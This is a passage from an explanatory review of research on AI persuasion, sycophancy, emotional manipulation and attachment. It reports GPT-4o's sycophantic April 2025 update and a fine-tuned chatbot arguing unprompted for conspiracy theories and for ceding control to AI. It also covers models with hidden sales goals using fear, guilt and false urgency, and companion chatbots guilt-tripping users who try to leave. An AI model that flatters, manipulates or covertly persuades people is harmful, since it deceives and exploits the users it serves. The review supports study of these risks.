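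This confirms that real approval data can teach a model to seek approval at the expense of being useful. But the behaviour it learned was clumsy and, if anything, drove people away. Han and colleagues did not check whether the model targeted vulnerable users. If 2 per cent of the hearts came from such users, the reward model would have had about 2,000 examples from them, and nobody knows whether that is enough for a model to learn a separate strategy for them.

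In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

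The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on user ratings, but it fits the theory well.

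According to OpenAI, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because users had liked it. Those users were giving the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so their response was a poor check on the training. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to try some models on volunteers first.

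In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it would not help someone like Maya, who becomes more satisfied the longer the flattery lasts.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Training could also make a model argue for things that neither the user nor the developer asked it to promote. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Persuasion* with the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A simulated user doubted a claim, and another model judged whether the chatbot's reply tried to talk the user into it. The researchers first adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it act evil, be sycophantic or make things up. None of these adjustments reliably made it more likely to try to persuade the user.

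Retraining the model had a much larger effect. After Chang and colleagues trained it on arguments about harmless topics, with all the deceptive arguments removed, it argued for conspiracy theories 59 per cent of the time, up from 23. For claims that people should give up control over AI, the rate rose from 25 to 33 per cent, and for plainly harmful claims, such as that the user should kidnap someone, from 0 to 4 per cent. A company that trains a chatbot to sell shoes might therefore also make it more likely to argue for unrelated claims, including harmful ones. But the experiment used one small model and one set of training data, and no human checked the judgements.

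Estimates of how common unprompted persuasion is also depend on what researchers count. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday requests for advice with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The techniques it counted include encouragement and citing evidence, and the most common was a logical appeal, which appeared in 69 per cent of replies. Most of this is ordinary helpful advice, and much of it would count as rational persuasion. Reddit users who answered the same questions used one of these techniques only 63 per cent of the time, but they relied more on negative emotion and occasionally made threats.

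Even a count of only manipulative tactics would not measure their effect. In experiments with human participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used such tactics (propensity) did not consistently predict how much it changed what people believed or did (efficacy).

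## Experiments on AI persuasion

To test whether a chatbot changes people's minds, researchers ask for their opinions before and after they talk to it. They randomly assign some people to the persuasive chatbot and others to a different activity, so any average difference between the groups, beyond chance, comes from the conversation. In these experiments, AI systems have moved political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale in about ten minutes, more than expert humans managed by typing. Most of the shift fades within months. There is much less evidence about manipulation in particular.

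### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on tens of thousands of British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, the chatbots moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers then identified what made some chatbots more persuasive than others.

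| What changed | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later release of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when they all received the same further training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

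The draft replies in the third row came from a method like the one companies use to train chatbots on approval. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest score. This raised Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no measurable effect. If small models can catch up this easily, restricting access to the largest ones won't limit persuasive AI to a few groups.

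No method of using personal information added more than one point to the models' persuasive effect. The models had the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and other details. This result is the most surprising, because many people fear an AI that finds the argument each person can't resist. It is good evidence against that fear when the AI is choosing political arguments in one short conversation. It doesn't cover an assistant that someone has used for a year, or the targeting of susceptible users in Williams's experiment.

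Giving people a lot of information worked best. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Models were less persuasive than with the plain instruction when they tried to recast an issue in terms of the listener's moral values or used deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen without judgement and exchange personal experiences.

But the models' claims became less accurate as they made more of them. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

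Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the best choices for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 factual claims in a conversation, and three in ten would be false. This kind of influence is hard to classify. The chatbot offers reasons, as in rational persuasion, but nobody can check 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation, and the false ones would leave people with false beliefs.

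Models were also more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear benefit from either interaction or tailored messages in two American studies. The two teams agree fairly well about tailoring but not about interaction, where Hackenburg's unusually large sample makes a gap of three or four points easier to detect.

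Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained one month later.

### Candidates, and why points are not votes

Opinions about a policy may be easier to move than opinions about a famous politician. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature* study. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to chatbots that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to the Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants and chatbots exchanged three rounds of messages.

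In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters, and Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, according to Smithsonian magazine. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people respectively, according to Scientific American, and the chatbots moved ratings by about 10 points. They also produced a double-digit shift on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. The effect in the US presidential race may have been smaller because most Americans had already heard nearly everything there was to say about Trump. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

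Arguments about policy and specific evidence worked better than talk about a candidate's personality, which fits Hackenburg's result. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, despite having the same instructions to be truthful.

An average shift of 3 points on this scale doesn't show how many voters changed sides. Suppose 1,000 voters rate how likely they are to support a candidate. Of these, 450 give a rating of 5, another 450 give 95, and the remaining 100 are spread evenly between 10 and 90. If a chatbot raises everyone's rating by 3 points, only about four people, those who started just below 50, cross the midpoint, and the candidate gains about 0.4 per cent of the vote. If it instead moves 30 people from 5 to 95 and nobody else, the average also rises by about 3 points, but the candidate gains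 3 per cent of the vote.

Vargiu and Nai compare the American result with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two effects are measured in different units, so the comparison is weaker than it seems. The American result also measures only stated intentions, and in a real campaign the other candidate would have a chatbot too.

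### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI persuasion with that of skilled people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions in writing with an AI or a human, without learning which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all had instructions to argue by presenting information.

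The human side had a financial incentive to win, since the best performers in each expert group received up to £1,000. The debaters also chose which issues everyone would argue about and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
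| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters about eight more hours of practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 individual humans was reliably better than the AI.

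The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The lead therefore depended on length, speed or both, but the experiment can't show which matters more because it changed them together. At roughly human length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, which is still remarkable given that anybody can have thousands of copies of it.

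Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the handicap. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But something else must matter too, because the handicapped AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Coaching gave the debaters 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies an increase from about three claims to between four and five.

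Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of their partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt that the partner had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These results weaken the hope that people will protect themselves by spotting dishonest AI.

The fourth experiment involved real money, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the only AI tested. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with the AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. The canvassers had to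 type, and their skill presumably depends partly on voice and face.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. The AI was the best persuader anyone has tested, but its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to a very small but detectable 1.9 among those who answered questions about their political opinions five to ten months after their single conversation. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

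### Who moves, and when

Average persuasion effects hide large differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, not only at the beginning and end. They sorted 84 of the resulting records into two groups. In 44 of them, people's opinions hardly changed. In the other 40, opinions changed a lot early in the conversation, then went part of the way back before settling.

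If this pattern holds more widely, an average shift of 10 points might mean that half of the people shifted by 20 points and the rest didn't shift at all. But the sample is small, and the sorting method splits people into as many groups as researchers ask for, so the shifts may instead fall along a continuous range. Shifts were smaller when messages appealed to the speaker's authority or trustworthiness, which is a little reassuring.

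GPT-5 could also influence participants' opinions about their own lives. In one version of the experiment, 106 people brought a real decision, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and the AI argued against their initial view. Their views shifted significantly more than those of people who had chatted about something irrelevant. The experiment did not measure whether this affected what they did.

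Moore and colleagues also compared real participants with language models that played participants. Another AI rated how human each conversation and its changes of opinion looked. Real people scored 80 out of 100 and the ordinary simulations about 65. The simulated people gave in too easily to a crude persuader, which is another reason not to use experiments with simulated users to estimate how often manipulation succeeds.

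### Testing for manipulation directly

In all these studies, the AI mostly gave arguments. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to measure manipulation itself. They used Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, personal finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India).

Participants first gave an opinion from 0 to 100. Those in the policy experiments rated a proposal, those in the finance experiments divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and those in the health experiments chose between two food supplements. Chance then put them in one of three conditions:

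- The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- The model had the same hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- There was no AI. Participants turned over cards on a screen, and the cards also favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, give up part of a bonus for a cause, stake money on their chosen fund, or pay for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers revealed that the funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious.

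Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, turning people against an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the persuading model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. The second figure is more worrying, because a business could easily give a chatbot a sales target without mentioning manipulation.

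Both figures are approximate. The judging model was 95 per cent accurate on clear cases, but agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set chosen to be difficult. Experts and the model agreed only slightly better than chance on a small sample of these difficult cases. People disagree about whether a given sentence exaggerates a danger or gives fair warning, and software cannot settle that disagreement. The rates were more than twice as high with simulated participants, at 64.5 and 22.3 per cent.

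The percentages below come from the study's outcome counts. "Changed sides" means that someone who initially opposed the model's or the cards' position crossed the midpoint towards it.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
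| Finance: staked part of a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, the AI clearly did better than the cards. But on the outcomes in the first four rows, any advantage that a model told to manipulate had over one given only a goal could be due to chance. The main exception in finance was among people who already leaned the model's way. Of these, 49 per cent strengthened their view considerably when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 42 per cent when it was not.

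Propensity was therefore a poor guide to efficacy. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt than in others, and changed more in those that maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did. These are only correlations, and a model may well appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

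The table also doesn't show that manipulation caused the shifts in the first column. Even when the model was told to manipulate, about 70 per cent of its replies in the policy conversations contained none of the eight cues, so ordinary argument may have caused most of the change. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy because it counts any change towards the goal.

The health results were much weaker. The model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences (50 per cent against 58). The researchers suggest that safety training made the model stiff on medical subjects, and participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. That would also explain why explicit instructions helped more here than elsewhere, since the model conversed poorly without them.

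Much of the difference between subjects came from the cards, however. The study reports its effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with the AI to the odds with the cards. For strengthening an existing view in finance, 316 people did and 328 didn't with the manipulative AI, compared with 99 and 489 with the cards, so the ratio is

$$\frac{316/328}{99/489} \approx 4.8.$$

The same ratio for health, where people chose supplements, is only 1.04. Yet the manipulative AI strengthened the views of more people in health (59 per cent) than in finance (49 per cent). The ratios differ because the health cards, which quoted reviews from imaginary users, strengthened the views of 58 per cent of people, while the finance cards, written in the style of stock analysts, did so for only 17 per cent. Comparing the AI with one-sided cards is a demanding and realistic test, since people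 do read one-sided material. But it doesn't show how many people would have changed their answers after reading nothing, and it makes rankings of the topics unreliable.

Results also differed between countries, and India stood out most. Indian participants were more likely than the others to take action on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. So a safety test may miss problems in countries where it wasn't run, or changes in behaviour if it measures only beliefs.

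### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same abilities can do good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each explained the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, while a comparison group talked with the AI about something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

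That effect lasted far longer than the political effects, most of which were gone after a month. Perhaps this is because people who learn that a piece of evidence is wrong have no reason to believe it again, whereas people who hear arguments for a policy will soon hear arguments against it. This is also about as close to rational persuasion as an experiment gets, because the AI responded to people's own reasons with evidence they could check.

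Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories, so conversation with an AI does not automatically favour the truth. An AI that people perceive as politically biased is worse at correcting misconceptions, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. In the version of the experiment that emphasised bias most, participants rated the AI 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Anyone who wanted to stop people from hearing corrections could therefore attack the chatbot's reputation instead of answering its arguments.

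### Paid, brief and debriefed

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who signed up for paid online studies, whereas a campaign or a fraudster would have to earn people's attention. In the debating experiments, the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing policy with an unknown chatbot that contacted them. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate how well AI persuasion works in ordinary life, where people can ignore it and rival messages compete with it.

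Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that politeness is unlikely to last for months, so the 1.9 points that remained probably reflect a real change of opinion. That argument supports the small lasting effect better than the large immediate one, because politeness could explain part of the effect that disappeared.

The sessions were short, which probably makes them understate what a long relationship could do. Suppose that one conversation moves someone 10 points, that 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later, and that the person has a similar conversation every month. Just after each conversation, the total shift approaches

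$$10\,(1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \cdots) = \frac{10}{1-0.4} \approx 17 \text{ points}.$$

On these assumptions, repeating the conversations monthly increases the effect somewhat, but it soon levels off, and it fades once the conversations stop. Daily conversations would leave less time for fading and could have a much larger effect, unless people get bored or their views can't shift much further. None of these experiments tested which of these happens.

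Ethical limits are tightest for experiments on manipulation. Researchers can't let an AI talk people out of their savings or frighten them off real medicine, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and small bonuses, and made everyone watch a debriefing video and pass a quiz on it. Someone who will risk £1 on an AI's advice may not risk £10,000, and someone who sees through a stranger's sales pitch in a study may not question a companion they have confided in for a year. The companions in Beth Barnes's scenario would have that kind of relationship with millions of people, which a brief conversation between strangers can't reproduce.

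## Experiments on attention, attachment and flattery

A persuasion experiment usually lasts no more than fifteen minutes, but people return to social media feeds and chatbots every day, and the companies that run them often earn more when they do. Experiments show that these products can keep people longer than they intended, fill their feeds with political posts they say they don't want, and leave them attached to software that does them no measurable good. Most of these effects are small, and the longest of these experiments ran for about seven weeks.

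### What engagement ranking selects

Twitter's feed algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would, for example, reply to them, repost them or linger on them for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited this system with 806 American users. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed, then had the person rate all of them in random order. The second set is a good comparison because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system.

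The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings normally vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). They left readers angrier (0.27) but slightly happier (0.12), and made them think worse of the other political side (0.17).

Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the recent tweets (0.06), but they liked its political choices less (0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so on politics it held people's attention without giving them what they said they wanted.

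Ranking by what people say they want has a drawback too. When the researchers re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers re-sorted only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might do better. They got a more balanced result by using hostility to break ties between tweets that users liked equally.

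### Changing the feed, or leaving it

How someone feels just after reading a tweet may not last. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, when Twitter was becoming X. About three quarters already used the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested both switching it on and switching it off.

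Switching on X's feed algorithm made people use X more and moved some of their political views to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common among those who switched, at 41 per cent compared with 33 per cent. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views.

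Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing even in a chronological feed. So an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as earlier ones on Facebook and Instagram did, can find no effect even if the algorithm changed people's views when they first used it. However, the result for switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people. They had all been using the chronological feed, which most users don't choose, so they may differ from other users.

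Neither switch affected people's wellbeing, party loyalty or affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other one). That seems to conflict with Milli's result, but a slightly worse opinion of opponents after reading one tweet may fade. A sharper change to a feed can affect polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension changed the ranking of hostile political posts in people's X feeds, and this changed how they felt about the other party.

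Leaving a platform altogether makes people feel a little better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2020 American election in which researchers paid some users to give up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. If the index follows a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A typical psychological intervention, with an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, would move them to the 61st. The Instagram result is shaky because it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the many other outcomes the researchers tested.

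People who gave up Instagram moved all the time they saved to other phone apps, and those who gave up Facebook moved most of it. The experiment therefore mainly compares one app with others and provides little evidence about life with less screen time. It also included only people willing to leave the platform for $25 a week, and those who would have found it hardest to give up may well have refused.

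### Goodbyes that keep people talking

A feed can only show people something else to look at, but a chatbot can answer when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports data from three chatbots in which between 12 and 23 per cent of conversations included a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. A company that wants to keep its users can therefore often tell when they are about to leave.

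In a test of how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted at a secret or said the chatbot would suffer alone. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used such a tactic.

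Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without pressing them to stay. The audit doesn't show that the other companies designed their chatbots' replies to keep users, though they had a financial reason to do so. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which are created by users. A clingy reply may come from the character's description or from romantic fiction in the model's training data.

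De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. After a 15-minute chat with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 people said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed (seconds) | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 |
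| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in the story) | 63 | 1.6 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The hint of something unsaid made people curious, and the pushier replies worked partly by making them angry, so that they stayed to complain or to correct the chatbot. Many stayed to be polite. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. In 250 of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the people said again that they were leaving.

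This is good evidence of manipulation, but the time involved was tiny, less than a minute and a half in the best case, and Jessie was a stranger. In a final experiment, people saw the tactics as manipulative and were more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. The reply that kept people longest was one of the less offensive ones, though, so a company that tested its farewells could probably find a version that most users would put up with.

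### Loneliness, and who uses chatbots most

People also stay with AI companions because they benefit from them. De Freitas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The conversations reduced loneliness, mainly because participants felt heard. But the experiment lasted only a week, and a new companion may be most appealing at first.

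OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a longer trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The trial, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), compared three ways of communicating (typing, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) and three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal and open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5.

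The randomly assigned versions had only slightly different effects. People who spoke to the chatbot ended up a little less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, particularly with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but, if anything, less dependent on the chatbot.

The result that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, whichever version they had. But participants chose how much to use it. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use it heavily, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. The finding that the benefits of voice shrank with heavy use has the same weakness. The trial also can't show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than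 having none, since everybody in it had one.

Surveys are also inconclusive. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of regular companion chatbot users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. People who used the chatbots more had fewer social contacts, but they may have turned to a chatbot because they had few friends.

### A month with a friendlier machine

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has studied what happens when people cannot choose how friendly their chatbot is. In a talk on the institute's work, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen defines relationship-seeking as a model's ability to produce replies that encourage people to treat it as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions.

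Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to warm behaviour. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. At the warm end, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about its own life. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the model on 100-point scales after every conversation, as the study was designed partly to track how their opinions changed.

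At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. The warm versions were never more helpful. Yet people who used them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. These two differences are the best evidence so far that a chatbot can make people want more of something even as they enjoy it less. They also suggest that someone like Maya, the novelist with the flattering chatbot, might both crave such treatment and tire of it.

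People became most attached to a model about halfway between the unaltered model and the warmest version, and were put off by one that claimed a great deal of feeling. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had grown steadily warmer, with the typical 2025 model a little over halfway to the level that produced the most attachment. Giving the model a memory of past conversations made little difference, much as personal information had added little to political persuasion.

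Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their enjoyment and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. They describe the 23 per cent who enjoyed the AI less but missed it more as showing signs of dependency. About 25 per cent of people would land in this group by chance if both trends were random and unrelated, so the comparison between versions is more informative. One extra person landed in the group for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Warm models combined with emotional conversations added one person for every 11, compared with cold models and political conversations.

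Sadness at parting also rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the AI, so part of the trend may reflect the end of the study. A less subjective test, which let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, had mixed results. Forty-four per cent did so, and the odds were twice as high as in a separate group that had talked to the AI only once, although people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. But on average the warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

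The warm versions lifted people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks there was no detectable difference in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who had discussed their feelings were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help people rather than harmed them.

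The one-week loneliness study and the four-week trial are compatible, because a one-week study measures the pleasure before it fades. The British sample was also representative of the general population, and most people in it may not have been lonely enough to benefit much. An average effect near zero can't rule out that a companion could help a housebound widower far more than the average participant, or harm a teenager in crisis far more.

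### When the company changes the companion

Attachment makes a person vulnerable when someone else controls what they are attached to. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that customers felt their companion's identity had ended, and that those who felt this were more likely to mourn it.

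Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues* for the Harvard Gazette, describes a larger study that De Freitas and other colleagues published in 2026. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, the Replika update and the launch of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become somebody else. Of the posts about losing an attachment, 20 per cent for Replika and 15 per cent for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

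People who post on these forums are probably keener than most users, and the words they use are not enough for a diagnosis. The posts also cannot show how long the grief lasted beyond a month. But they do show that some people are attached enough to be hurt by a software update. De Freitas does not regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself, since it can give people real security; the risk is that it exposes them to the decisions of a company.

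The GPT-5 case also shows how hard it is to remove flattery. The update reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic, as critics had asked, and some users felt bereaved. A company must then choose between upsetting its most attached customers and keeping the behaviour that attached them. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) points out that no platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end, although new rules to protect vulnerable users will probably end more of them.

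### Advice that takes your side

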